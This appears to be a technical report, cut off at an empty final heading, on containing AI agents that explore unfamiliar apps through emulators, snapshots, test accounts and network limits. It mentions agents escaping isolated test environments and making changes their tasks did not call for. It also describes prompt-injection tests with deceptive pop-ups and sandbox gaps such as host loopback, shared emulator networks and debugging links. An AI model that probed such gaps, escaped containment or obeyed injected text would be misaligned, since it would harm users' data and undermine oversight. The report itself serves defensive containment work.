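# Emulators, Snapshots and Disposable Accounts as Containment for Agents Exploring Apps

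## Agents that learn an app by using it, and what containment must do

A screen-operating agent is an AI system that uses a phone or computer through the same interface as a person. It receives pictures of the screen and responds by tapping, typing and scrolling. When its training did not cover an app, the agent often has to find out what the buttons do, and the obvious way is to press them. Using an app to learn how it works, before or apart from doing a user's task, is called exploration. Exploration can have real effects, as when an agent finds out what a button in a shopping app does by placing an order.

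Containment is meant to keep an agent's trials away from the user's real device, accounts and money. Developers run the app in a virtual machine or an emulator, a program that runs a complete virtual phone, with its own system, storage and apps, on another computer. They save the virtual machine's or emulator's state and restore it after a trial. They sign in with test accounts, use test payments, or replace the app with an imitation. Each method prevents only some consequences, and which ones it prevents depends mostly on where the app stores what the agent changed.

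### How a screen agent works

*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) describes the basic cycle for Android. The model receives a screenshot of the current screen and a summary of what has happened so far, then chooses to touch or swipe the screen, enter text or press a button. The phone carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

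Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents a setup in which the model returns a request, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates, and a program that the developer runs performs the click and sends back the result. Containment can be enforced at this program, because whoever runs it decides which machine receives the click, which account the app has open and which parts of the network it can reach. Anthropic requires a sandboxed environment, isolated from the developer's own system. In its guide to the same kind of agent, OpenAI advises a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, limited network access, and a person's approval before the agent makes changes.

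Human approval works for an agent booking a restaurant table but poorly for one exploring an app, because an agent trying hundreds of controls would ask hundreds of times, and the person answering may not know what an unfamiliar button does either. Claude, Anthropic's model, can also return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, so Anthropic tells developers who want a human check to run it before each action. Otherwise a change that takes several steps can be complete before anybody has looked.

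### Why it explores, and how GUI-explorer does it

Models know a good deal about interfaces in general, but that knowledge doesn't cover the details of every app. *GUI-Xplore* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that experience with PayPal does not teach an agent how to operate WeChat, or vice versa. *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) adds that the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo has no shopping cart, and that Amazon's shopping app went through 30 versions in 2024. It also reports that GPT-4o, then a leading model, misread the icon that starts music recognition in the app QQ Music, and wrongly described 18.2% of 500 interface elements from 43 apps. Newer models probably misread fewer icons, but no model's training covers an update released last week. *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent without a lasting map of the app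 has to work out where a given setting is again for every task.

People handle the same problem by first clicking around, and Sun and colleagues modelled their approach on that habit. Programs that explore apps automatically are older than these agents. *PhoneCLI* (2026) begins its history with Android testing crawlers, which tried to reach as many screens as possible and find crashes.

GUI-explorer is a good example because it explores without human help and its prompts are published. To set its own goals, the program first takes a screenshot and reads the app's manifest, a file in which the developer of an Android app declares its screens, often under descriptive names (the paper cites "PaymentActivity"). From these, the model proposes realistic user tasks of 10 to 30 steps. The manifest keeps the model from inventing features that the app lacks. For example, the music player Retro Music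 declares a screen called ShareInstagramStory, so a goal might be to open the "Most played" list and share the top song to an Instagram story.

The agent then attempts a goal, taking at most 30 steps in the published experiments. From the state it reaches, it proposes up to ten further goals and follows one chain to a maximum depth of five before trying the alternatives. The program restores the saved state before each alternative, so that each one starts from the same point. A full tree of this shape would hold more than 100,000 goals. The actual runs must have covered a small part of that, since 46 apps yielded about 1,300 notes, but restoring is still a routine and frequent step of the method.

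Each step produces a record of the screen before, the action, and the screen after. If the two screens look nearly identical, the program assumes the action did nothing and discards the record. It would therefore also discard a tap that changed only something on a remote server. For each remaining record, the model compares the two screens and writes a sentence or two on what the element does, such as "Clicking this button opens search history", and the program files the note under a picture of the element. The model writes a note even when the attempt failed, as long as the screen visibly changed.

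When a user later sets a task, the program looks up notes for the elements on the current screen, has the model rank them by usefulness for the task, and adds them to the prompt as tips. With these notes, GPT-4o completed 53.7% of the hardest single-app English tasks in SPA-Bench, a test built on everyday phone apps, compared with 42% for the best earlier agent. However, Lee and colleagues saw no consistent gain from exploration notes in their own tests.

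Containment has to account for the kind of goal this procedure produces. The prompt calls for tasks that cover both basic and advanced features, including editing and sharing, and one of its sample goals is to post "Great content!" as a comment under a video. It contains no instruction to leave out purchases, messages or deletions. That is reasonable, because those functions are a large part of what there is to learn, but it means that safety depends entirely on the environment in which the agent runs.

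Other explorers take more care to return to the previous screen. The one in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) runs on controlled real devices and tries to go back after each action. If it lands somewhere unexpected, it replays a known route from the start, and it restarts the app only when it has no route to replay. Orsini and colleagues' explorer also checks that it has returned before it tries the next control. Both procedures verify only the screen, so an agent that deletes an event and then returns to the month view passes the check even though the event is gone. Orsini and colleagues clearly did not rely on this check for safety. They explored only on dedicated test devices with disposable accounts, and their test of the finished agents ends at the right screen, before any final step that might send, buy or delete something.

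An agent can also make unwanted changes while pursuing an ordinary goal. In one of GUI-explorer's test tasks, the agent did not recognize that a filled icon in a dictionary app meant a word was already saved, so it pressed the icon and removed the word from the saved list. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counted such accidents using imitation apps in which a program compares the entire state before and after a run. Across nine models carrying out assigned tasks, between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs changed something the task did not call for. An exploring agent has no assigned task to guide it, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

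### Five actions in a calendar app

Suppose that an agent is learning a calendar app on its user's own phone. The app is invented and its features are ordinary. The agent does five things:

1. It adds an event.
2. It invites a contact to the event.
3. It deletes another event that looks like a duplicate.
4. It turns on cloud sync.
5. It starts a free trial of the paid version.

These actions look much alike on the screen, a tap or two and a confirmation, but they can change things in five places. The first is the device, where device-side state is everything the phone or computer stores, including files, app databases, settings and memory. The second is the app's server, where server-side state is everything a service stores on its own computers, such as orders, messages, sessions and account settings. The third is a linked service, which is a second service, such as cloud storage or contacts,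 that the explored app can read or change through a connected account. The fourth is other people, including their inboxes, calendars and memories. The fifth is the payment provider, which holds the card and the subscription.

| Action | Device | App's server | Linked service | Other people | Payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an event | New entry in the app's database | | | | |
| Invite a contact | Guest list on the event | Record of the invitation | Contacts account, if the app looks up the address there | An email, perhaps a calendar entry | |
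| Delete a duplicate | Entry gone | | | Cancellation notice, if the event had guests | |
| Turn on cloud sync | Changed setting, stored login | Copy of every event | Access to the connected cloud account | Changes visible to anyone who shares the calendar | |
| Start a free trial | Paid features unlocked | Account marked as on trial | | | Subscription with a renewal date |

The empty cells depend on the order of events. Before the agent turns on sync, the test event and the deletion exist only on the phone. Sync then uploads the calendar, including the test event, and if the user keeps the same calendar on a laptop, the deletion may be copied there too. A later action can therefore make an earlier, harmless one harmful. The trial's effect is delayed in a different way, because the charge falls due weeks after the agent has finished.

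Real apps scatter their state at least this widely. Wu and colleagues write that everyday apps are hard to use in controlled experiments partly because the state that matters to a task is spread across the app's own storage, caches and remote services, where an experimenter can neither read nor reset it. The risks they list include real messages, real transfers and permanent account changes.

### Confinement, reversibility and realism

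People can mean different things by a "safe" place for an agent to practise. Confinement means that a trial affects only the devices, accounts and records set aside for it. Reversibility means that someone can undo the effects afterwards. Realism means that the agent sees what the real app would show.

Reversibility needs the most care because "undo" is an imprecise word. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever wants to restore that state must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The requirements were written for agents that call software tools directly, but they also apply to taps on a screen. The new calendar event can meet all three, but the invitation fails the last one when the email arrives, whatever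 happens to the event afterwards.

When a service can't be restored exactly, there may still be a compensating action, a new operation that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as cancelling a free trial. Compensation tends to leave something behind. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, deleting a newly created database table left an empty internal table that had not been there before. Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their most severe class, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to an outsider. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two reviewed a sample of 148 tools, the reviewer agreed exactly on only 75, but chose a more severe rating in 67 of the disagreements.

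Undoing a change can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after somebody else had edited it, this erased the later edit. On the user's own phone, restoring the calendar to its nine o'clock state would delete a dentist's appointment that the user entered at ten. This is a strong argument for exploring on a separate device, even where restoring works perfectly.

In practice, a containment method can meet one of the three aims without meeting the others. Restoring the user's phone gives some reversibility but no confinement, because it removes the event after the invitation has already gone out. A test account on the real service provides confinement but not reversibility. The agent can invite a second test account without bothering anyone, but if the service allows one free trial per account and the agent starts it, restoring the phone won't make that account eligible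 again.

Achieving the other two usually reduces realism. Cutting the emulator off from the network confines the agent almost completely, but the agent then learns that the sync button produces an error message, not what syncing does. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in testing agents. Simplified apps lack the complexity of real ones, while live commercial apps change their recommendations, advertisements, account states and content between runs, so two agents with the same task may not face the same app. Some researchers leave the difficult apps out. Lee and colleagues dropped the Instagram and Walmart tasks from one of their benchmarks because remote servers govern those apps. That is a sound choice for comparing agents, but a heavy loss for someone who wants notes that will work on a user's phone, since the apps that depend most on servers are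 also the ones where a careless trial can affect strangers or charge a bank card. How much a loss of realism matters depends on transfer, the degree to which what the agent learned in containment still works on the real app, device and account.

### The terms for the tools

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state of a virtual device or machine at one moment, and restoring it returns the machine to that state. A snapshot can include memory as well as files, so that programs running when it was taken resume where they were.

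The recovery boundary separates the state that a restore puts back from the state that keeps its changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Safe to Resume?* for agents that save and reload their own progress, but their model applies equally to a phone. A restore returns everything inside the boundary to the moment of the snapshot, while the outside world, which in their model includes remote services, payment systems and mailboxes, stays in its current state. The result can be a combination of states that never existed together before. For an emulator running the calendar app, the boundary normally encloses only the virtual phone.

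A disposable test account is one that someone creates for trials and plans to discard, and it holds no real person's data. Using one doesn't move the containment boundary, but it means that the account's records outside that boundary belong to a test user instead of a real person.

A simulated copy imitates an app and gives the experimenter control of its whole state, including what a server would hold. Wu and colleagues' MobileGym stores this state as structured text that a program can save, reset and compare, so a reset also restores messages, balances and orders. The contacts an agent invites are entries in that text rather than real people.

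## Running the app in a virtual machine or emulator

A virtual machine runs a desktop system such as Windows or Linux as software on another computer, much as an emulator runs a phone's system. Programmers call the real computer the host and the system running inside it the guest. Both methods work without help from the app's developer.

### What the boundary separates

Google's Android Emulator boots its own kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. *Start the emulator from the command line*, a guide in Google's Android Developers documentation, lists the files that serve as the phone's storage. The Android system comes from a read-only image shared by all virtual phones of the same type. Whatever the apps write, including their settings and databases, goes into a separate file for each virtual phone. If the agent from the calendar example deletes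 an event in the emulator, the app edits its database as it would on any phone, and on the host this changes that one file.

An app in the guest also can't list or stop the host's programs, and the host runs the entire virtual phone as one ordinary program. A new virtual phone has only the apps that came with its system image, and nobody has signed in to it, so it holds none of the user's contacts, photos or saved passwords.

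A container is a lighter alternative to a virtual machine. It gives a group of programs their own files and hides the rest of the machine from them, but they run on the host's kernel. Anthropic provides a sample setup that puts a small Linux desktop, with Firefox and LibreOffice, in a Docker container. A container protects against an exploring agent's ordinary mistakes about as well as a virtual machine does, since a document that the agent deletes disappears only from the container. It protects the host less well against a program that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel. A program in a virtual machine would have to break out of the guest's kernel and then find another flaw in the software that imitates the hardware. OpenAI says its own container setup is suitable for local experiments on a trusted host, and recommends isolated hosts or virtual machines for a service that other people use.

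Both methods confine the app, but they confine the agent only if it has no other way to act. Anthropic's sample request gives the model a tool for running shell commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, and the developer's program determines where those commands run. If they run on the host, the agent can delete host files without touching the virtual phone. Anthropic also offers a consumer feature that lets Claude use the apps and files on the user's own computer. One suggested use is to open a phone simulator and look for usability problems in an app the user has developed. The simulator then contains the app but not the agent, which has access to the whole desktop, so a click that misses the simulator's window lands in the user's own programs.

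### The network and neighbouring emulators

The network is the largest gap in an emulator's containment. According to Android Developers, the emulator can pass on all outbound TCP and UDP connections, within the limits of the host's system and network. The calendar app can therefore send its invitation from an emulator just as it would from a real phone.

The emulator also reserves an address, 10.0.2.2, that leads to the host's loopback interface, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Programmers often leave a test database or a local web server there without a password, because they expect only local programs to connect. An agent that opened such a server's admin page in the emulated phone's browser could change real data. The simplest protection is to run the emulator on a machine that has nothing else on it.

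Until 2026, each emulator sat behind its own virtual router, and two emulators on one computer couldn't connect to each other without manual setup. Jenkins (2026) announced in *Test Multi-Device Interactions with the Android Emulator* that, from version 36.5, all emulators on a host share a virtual network by default. This helps people who test multiplayer games or file sharing, but it weakens the separation between explorations that run side by side. An agent learning a file-sharing app could send a file to another agent's emulator.

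Android Developers' *Wi-Fi* describes a startup option, `-feature -Wifi`, that removes the simulated Wi-Fi on which the sharing depends. Android Open Source Project's *Allow to disable Wi-Fi p2p features* adds an option that disables only the peer-to-peer functions, although its stated purpose is to debug Wi-Fi performance. Neither option takes the virtual phone offline, because it also has an Ethernet connection, which Android Developers lists as providing access to the internet and the host.

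### The debugging connection

Android Debug Bridge, or adb, lets a program on the host install apps on a phone, copy files to and from it, and send it commands. In *GhostEI-Bench*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used adb commands to make deceptive pop-ups appear on a virtual phone at chosen moments, such as when an agent was about to enter sensitive data. The programs that carry out an agent's taps commonly use adb, so closing it completely is often impractical.

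During exploration, the more likely problem is that a command reaches the wrong phone. Adb treats an emulator like a physical device, so if the user's own phone is connected to the same computer with debugging on, adb lists both. The program that relays the agent's taps should include the emulator's serial number in every command, and the user's phone should stay unplugged.

### Folders, clipboard and hardware

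Most of the remaining openings depend on how the machine is configured. In Google's emulator, the microphone is off by default for privacy and performance reasons, according to Android Developers' *Extended controls, settings, and help*. Genymotion's *Clipboard* documents that clipboard sharing is also off by default in Genymotion, a commercial Android emulator. Android Developers' *Emulator release notes* record that Google's emulator gained access to the host's USB devices in December 2021.

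| Opening | Usual state | What an exploring agent could do through it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | Closed until someone connects a host folder | Edit or delete the user's own files | Share nothing, or share a read-only copy |
| Clipboard | Off in Genymotion; some versions of Google's emulator have a switch | Paste a password that the user has just copied into an app | Turn off clipboard sharing |
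| Microphone | Off | Record the room in a voice message | Leave the option for host audio input off |
| Camera | Simulated or the host's webcam, depending on settings | Post a photograph of the room | Set both cameras to `emulated` or `none` at startup |
| USB device | Needs setting up | Change files on a connected drive | Attach nothing |

Shared folders are a greater concern with desktop virtual machines and containers, where people often connect a folder to move files in and out. OpenAI warns against giving a container access to personal files, credentials or the Docker socket, the channel through which programs control Docker. A program that can use the socket can start another container with the host's folders attached.

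### Accounts signed in inside

No emulator setting keeps changes to a signed-in account inside the virtual phone. Installing an app from Google Play normally requires signing in with a Google account, which may also hold email, contacts, a calendar and a payment card. If that is the user's own account and the agent deletes a contact on the virtual phone, synchronization can delete it from the user's real phone as well. To prevent this, the user has to sign in with a different account or not at all.

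Other people's content can also reach the agent through an account or an open network. Anthropic cautions that using apps that require a login raises the risk from prompt injection, in which on-screen text overrides the user's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested this in emulators with 14 apps, including Gmail, Booking and AliExpress. Their 110 cases included harmful requests, sensitive information left on the device, and deceptive pop-ups and text messages. Excluding runs in which the agent failed at its task, many models fell wholly or partly for the attack in 40% to 55% of cases. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones probably resist better. However, an emulator doesn't stop an agent from passing on information already on the emulated device.

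### Restricting the network

A network limit has to be set outside the virtual phone, because an agent exploring the Settings app may turn off airplane mode. A firewall on the host can block the emulator like any other program, or the developer can run the emulator inside a virtual machine that has no network connection.

Without a network connection, apps that keep everything on the device, such as a calculator, a notes app or a player for stored music, still work. Apps that require a login at startup usually stop at the first screen, and feeds, online maps and shops show little. In the calendar app, the agent could still add and delete events, but it couldn't start the free trial. An invitation created offline could still go out later, because some apps queue messages and send them when the connection returns. Anyone who reconnects the phone after an offline session should first wipe it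 or restore an earlier state.

An **allow-list** permits connections only to named addresses. Anthropic recommends one to reduce exposure to malicious content, and OpenAI suggests rules that allow only the sites a task requires. It can be hard to know which addresses an unfamiliar app needs. A shopping app may load its pictures from one company's servers and send logins to another's, and if the list omits the second, the login never finishes. Apps that open links to arbitrary websites, such as browsers and news readers, lose most of their function.

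To build the list, a developer can run the app once on an open network, without the agent, and record which servers it contacts. The emulator's `-tcpdump` option saves this traffic to a file, and Android Developers' *Advanced emulator networking features* describes a similar recording for the simulated radios. Even a perfect list controls only where the app connects, so the invitation still goes out if the calendar's server is on the list.

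A **recording proxy** relays the phone's traffic and keeps a copy. Android Developers' *Set up Proxy with the Android Emulator* describes two kinds, only one of which can be active at a time. One of them, the emulator proxy, forwards all TCP traffic without decrypting it. Most apps keep working, but for encrypted connections the recording shows little beyond which servers the app contacted, when, and how much data passed. It doesn't redirect UDP, which many video calls and online games use, so that traffic is missing from the recording.

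A tool such as Charles Proxy can read encrypted web traffic through the Android system proxy if the tool's certificate is installed on the phone. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and many apps refuse to connect when the tool presents its own in place of the real server's. The Android Developers Blog (2016) announced that apps built for Android 7 or later would ignore certificate authorities added by the user unless the app opted in. Android Developers' *Network security configuration* lists this as the current default. It also describes pinning, by which an app accepts only particular certificates. Reading the traffic is therefore practical mainly for the app's own developer, whose debug version can trust additional authorities.

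Where decryption works, it can reveal activity that screenshots miss. GUI-explorer discards a tap when the screen looks unchanged afterwards, but a decrypted recording would show any request the tap had sent to the server. Recording alone doesn't stop requests, but some proxy tools can also block individual ones, which an allow-list can't do. A developer could let the calendar load its events and block the request that sends invitations, if they know which request that is.

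An exploring agent can also delete the system proxy's address by mistake, because it is stored in the phone's own Wi-Fi settings. If a firewall rule blocked every route except the proxy, the app would then lose its connection instead of sending unrecorded traffic.

### What AI developers advise

Anthropic recommends running computer-use agents in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and advises developers to avoid giving the model sensitive data such as account logins. The second recommendation is hard to follow when the app shows nothing until someone signs in, and Anthropic's documentation explains how to put a username and password in the prompt for such cases. For exploration, these should belong to a disposable test account, because the model receives them along with any untrusted text the app displays.

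For a deployed service, OpenAI adds separate authentication for each session, limits on computing resources and outbound connections, and an audited cleanup. Its sample container deletes its files when it stops, but screenshots saved on the host remain until someone removes them. An exploring agent can produce thousands of screenshots, and if anyone has signed in with a real account, some will show private messages or addresses.

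In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments meant to isolate them, so developers need to test isolation as well as configure it. A basic check is to open the virtual phone's browser and try addresses that should fail, including one outside the allow-list, the host's loopback address and a second emulator's address. The check is worth repeating after each emulator update, because version 36.5 connected previously separate emulators without anyone changing a setting.

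### Memory and processor cost

Running a complete phone for each agent takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk space and a cold start of 78 seconds for one emulator of AndroidWorld, a widely used test of phone agents. By those figures, a laptop with 16 GB of memory can run two or perhaps three emulators alongside its own software, which is enough to explore one user's apps one after another.

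Training an agent by trial and error can require hundreds of emulators at once. Wu and colleagues cite MAI-UI, a project that ran 512 emulators in parallel on ten servers with 960 virtual CPUs and 3,840 GB of memory in total. That is about 51 emulators per server, with 1.875 virtual CPUs and 7.5 GB of memory per emulator. This is two-thirds more memory than the 4.5 GB that Wu and colleagues measured, probably because of the servers' own software, spare capacity and a different configuration. Browser-hosted imitations of apps need roughly a tenth of an emulator's memory.

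Several of the precautions above call for running the emulator inside a virtual machine, which adds to the cost. The emulator needs the processor's virtualization features to run fast, and the outer machine has to pass them through. Some rented machines don't, which may be why MAI-UI used bare-metal servers, rented computers with no virtual machine in between.

Start-up time matters most for an explorer that repeatedly returns to the same state. At 78 seconds each, a thousand cold starts would take almost 22 hours on one emulator, not counting the exploration itself. Restoring a saved state avoids most of that wait.

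## Saving and restoring the device with snapshots

With a snapshot, an exploring agent can delete a calendar event, see what happens, and start its next trial on a phone that still has the event. Loading a snapshot restores only the state of the device itself.

### Saving and loading, step by step

Android Open Source Project's *Cuttlefish* sets out the procedure for Cuttlefish, a virtual Android phone that has supported snapshots since Android 15:

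1. The host suspends the phone. The virtual processors and simulated hardware stop, and the hardware's buffers pass on any data they still hold.
2. The host writes the state of the processors, the memory and the simulated hardware to a folder on its own disk.
3. The phone resumes.
4. To get the old state back, the developer stops the phone and launches it again from that folder.

Apps can resume after a load because the saved processor state includes the instruction that each processor was about to carry out.

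The pause keeps the parts of the snapshot consistent with each other. When the agent adds a calendar event, the app may hold it in memory for a moment before writing it to its database. If the host copied the database first and the memory a second later, the restored app could show an event that its database lacks.

According to Android Developers' *Snapshots*, a snapshot in Google's emulator preserves the entire virtual phone, including system settings, the state of apps and user data, and loading one is like waking a phone from sleep. Each virtual phone can have one Quick Boot snapshot and any number of general snapshots, which the developer saves deliberately. By default, the emulator saves the Quick Boot snapshot when it closes and loads that snapshot the next time it starts.

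That default suits app developers but not exploration. If the agent deletes half the calendar and someone then closes the emulator, the next session starts with the damaged calendar. The developer should turn off automatic saving and load a named general snapshot before each trial. A program can load the snapshot over adb, the debugging connection. *Device State Snapshots*, the design document for a phone-testing tool, gives the save and load commands and the emulator's possible replies, which are `OK` or `KO` with a reason. The tool treats a missing `OK` as a failure. An explorer should do the same, because otherwise a load may fail unnoticed and the next trial may start from the state the previous one left behind.

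### Saving less than the whole phone

AndroidWorld, a test for phone agents, saves much less. According to Wu and colleagues, it copies an app's private folder, which holds the app's database and settings, and later puts the copy back. The copy leaves out whatever the app holds in memory, and it can't restore accounts. AndroidWorld's general reset command only presses the Home button and clears a cache. It doesn't restart the phone or wipe any app.

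Restoring only an app's private folder works for AndroidWorld because its designers know what each task will change. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) has separate setup and cleanup code for each of its 116 tasks, and uses apps that need no login and can keep their data on the phone. Nobody knows in advance what an exploring agent will change. If it exports a calendar file to the Downloads folder, or follows a link to the system settings and turns off notifications, restoring the calendar's private folder undoes neither change. If the app is still running, it may also write its old data over the restored files, so it is safer to close it first.

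Physical phones have no full snapshots, but adb can back up the data of individual apps. *Device State Snapshots* describes a tool that does this, but someone has to confirm the backup on the phone's screen, within 30 seconds by default. Otherwise, the tool normally finishes the snapshot without the app data. It also skips apps whose developers have forbidden backups. Restoring is even riskier because the tool first clears the data of all apps and then puts back only what it saved, which by default covers only the app that was open when the snapshot was taken. On a user's own phone, restoring could erase far more data than the exploration did.

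Agents that work on a Linux desktop or command line can use process checkpoints, which save running programs without saving the whole machine. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines these with ZFS, a copy-on-write file system. ZFS leaves old data in place and writes changes elsewhere, so taking a snapshot copies almost nothing. Planarian waits for running commands to finish, freezes every process in the agent's container, saves their memory with the Linux tool CRIU, takes the ZFS snapshot, and lets the processes continue. To return to a saved state, it stops the container, restores the files, and then restores the processes.

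Saving memory quickly is difficult after a restore. CRIU can speed up a snapshot by saving only the memory pages that have changed since the last one, but Linux marks every page as changed after a restore, which forces a full save. An agent exploring an app restores constantly, so it would lose the speedup each time. Planarian clears the marks just before the restored programs resume. With 8 GB of memory in use, this made the first snapshot after a restore 11 times faster than CRIU's usual method.

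In tests on nine system administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to the total time, while complete snapshots added 20%. On 16 software configuration tasks, Planarian added less than 3% and complete snapshots added 59%. Planarian's overhead is low partly because it saves while the language model is composing its next response. It has a separate mechanism for reversing some changes on remote services.

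| Method | What it puts back | What it misses on the device | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google emulator snapshot | The whole virtual phone, including memory | Nothing | The same emulator version, system image and settings |
| Cuttlefish snapshot | The whole virtual phone, including memory | Nothing | Software graphics, shared folders off, a stop before each load |
| AndroidWorld's copy | One app's private files | Memory, accounts, other apps, system settings | Access to the app's private folder |
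| adb backup | System settings and the data of apps that allow it | Memory, apps that forbid backup | A person to confirm on the phone |
| Planarian's local half | Files and running programs in a container | Nothing in the container | Linux, ZFS and CRIU |

For exploring a phone app, a full emulator snapshot is the best choice. It doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will touch.

### The exploration loop

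With a snapshot in place, exploration can follow a simple loop:

```
prepare the phone: install the app, sign in, close welcome screens
save snapshot S
for each goal on the list:
    load S, check for OK, wait until the screen is still
    before = screenshot + copy of the app's database
    carry out the goal, up to a step limit
    after = screenshot + copy of the app's database
    changes = compare(before, after)
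    append goal, actions and changes to the notes on the host
    add newly discovered goals to the list
```

The comparison includes the database because screenshots can miss a change, as with the taps that GUI-explorer discards. Rawles and colleagues read the apps' databases over adb to judge whether an agent has completed a task, for example by checking for new or deleted rows. An explorer can use the same technique to detect that a tap deleted a calendar event in a month that wasn't on screen. Reading the databases generally requires root access (full administrative control of the phone), which some emulator images allow and ordinary phones don't.

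The last two lines of the loop write to the host, outside the snapshot. If the notes were in a file on the virtual phone, loading S would delete them along with the test event. The agent would then begin each trial without knowing about the earlier ones and would probably press the same promising button again. When the agent itself runs inside the virtual machine being restored, its notes have to be stored on another machine.

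Guo and colleagues point out that after a rollback, the model's running record of its actions describes effects that no longer exist. An unchanged record can mislead the model into looking for an event it created before the restore, but deleting the record discards the evidence of what failed. Planarian keeps the record and adds a message describing the rollback, the restored state, and what happened in earlier attempts from that point.

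An app explorer's lasting notes should therefore include only what stays true after a restore, such as "the plus button opens a form for a new event." They should leave out notes like "the calendar contains an event named Test," which becomes false as soon as snapshot S loads.

There is some evidence that rollback with memory helps an agent learn. Guo and colleagues had an agent play a version of Mario for 100 steps, and it scored 15 times as much when it could return to earlier states and read what had gone wrong from there. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Part of the improvement came from the snapshots themselves, because taking them changed the timing of the game. An agent with snapshots but no rollback also beat the agent without snapshots, though it scored less than the one that could go back. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rollback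 from the effect of memory.

### Several trials from one saved state

An agent often reaches a screen with several actions worth trying. In the calendar app, an open event may have options to edit, copy, share and delete it. If the agent tries them in sequence without restoring the device, the order matters, since it can't copy an event it has just deleted. Branching solves this by starting each trial from the same saved state.

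An explorer can load one snapshot repeatedly in a single emulator, or run several emulators that each hold a copy. *MAS-Bench* (2025), a test of phone agents, runs several emulators in parallel and rolls each one back to its own snapshot. Running several emulators takes less time but needs memory for each one.

Branches of ordinary files are far cheaper. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built BranchFS, a file system for agents that try several solutions to a problem at once, such as different fixes for a program. It works as follows:

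1. BranchFS freezes the original folder, so that nobody can change it while branches exist.
2. Each branch starts with an empty layer of its own. Reading a file gives the original, and the first change to a file copies the whole file into the branch's layer. A deletion leaves a marker there that hides the original.
3. A branch that succeeds can commit, which applies its deletions and changed files to the parent. The first commit wins, and BranchFS invalidates all the other branches.
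4. A branch that fails aborts, and BranchFS throws its layer away.

A branch can also have its own branches, which would suit GUI-explorer's chains of follow-up goals. A new branch is almost empty, so creating one took 292 to 317 microseconds whether the original folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing one kilobyte of changes took about as long, and committing one megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds.

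The first-commit rule suits an agent looking for one working fix. An exploring agent needs to learn from every branch, including the one that deleted the event, but has no reason to keep any of the resulting calendars. It should therefore abort every branch and write its notes outside them, because an abort deletes everything in the branch.

BranchFS is a poor fit for phone apps for now. It branches files but not the memory of running programs, so an app with a calendar open would not return to its earlier state. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would branch memory as well, but they haven't built it. BranchFS also doesn't undo what an app does over the network. If a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) contains an absolute path, it can lead out of the branch to the real folder, and an agent that edits a document through it could change the original.

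Planarian can branch both files and running programs, so an explorer could use it for a desktop app in a container. Guo and colleagues tested this with a search that saved and branched repeatedly while solving system administration tasks. Complete snapshots took 10 times as long as Planarian's incremental ones but made the whole search only 9% slower, because most of the saving happened while the program was waiting for the model.

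### Going back without a snapshot

On a live phone, an agent can return to its starting point only by operating the phone. *MobileExplorer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents whose model runs on the phone itself. A model with 2 billion parameters needed about 40 seconds per response on a Samsung Galaxy S24, while a tap and the resulting screen change take one or two seconds. MobileExplorer tries out buttons while it waits for the model.

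The program first lists the clickable elements on the screen and ranks them by how closely their labels match the user's task, with a penalty for elements it has already tried. It then computes a perceptual hash of the screen, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. It taps the top-ranked element, records what appears, and may go a few screens deeper. To return, it presses Back at most as many times as it went forward and compares the current screen's hash with the starting screen's.

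The Back button is unreliable because it may close a keyboard or skip several pages. If a tap opened a permission request, pressing Back may dismiss the request and leave the agent on an earlier screen than the one it started from. When the hashes differ too much, MobileExplorer goes to the Home screen and replays the recorded actions that led to the starting screen. After the model responds and the phone moves to a new screen, the program adds to the next prompt hints from any explored screens that resemble the new one.

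With a model of 4 billion parameters, the agent completed 59 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks (50.9%), compared with 54 (46.6%) for a similar agent that didn't explore. It needed 9.24 steps per task instead of 10.93 and took 15.9% less time, although the paper's abstract gives a 23% reduction for both. These results are for small models, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a system that solved all of AndroidWorld. The gain of 4.3 percentage points is also smaller than the variation Rawles and colleagues found when they ran one agent three times with different random task details, which gave scores from 26.3% to 33.2%.

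The more convincing result came when Huang and colleagues removed the return procedure. Success fell to 39.7%, well below that of the agent that didn't explore at all, so exploring apparently hurts an agent that loses its place.

Like the explorers described earlier, MobileExplorer checks only the screen, so changes to the app's data can remain after it returns to an earlier screen. Its ranking adds to the risk by favouring labels that resemble the task. If the user asks it to remove duplicate events from the calendar, "Delete" is likely to be among the first things it tries. The hash is also designed to tolerate small visual differences, so it may miss a switch that has changed from off to on.

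Replaying can add more unwanted changes. If the agent added an event on its way to the starting screen, going Home and repeating its actions adds a second one. MobileExplorer did slightly worse than the non-exploring agent on tasks that involve entering or editing data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sequences of actions such tasks require, but leftover changes from exploration could also have contributed. Replaying is reasonable for finding out where menus lead, but an agent that relies on it shouldn't be allowed to press anything that saves, deletes or sends.

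### When a restore fails on the device

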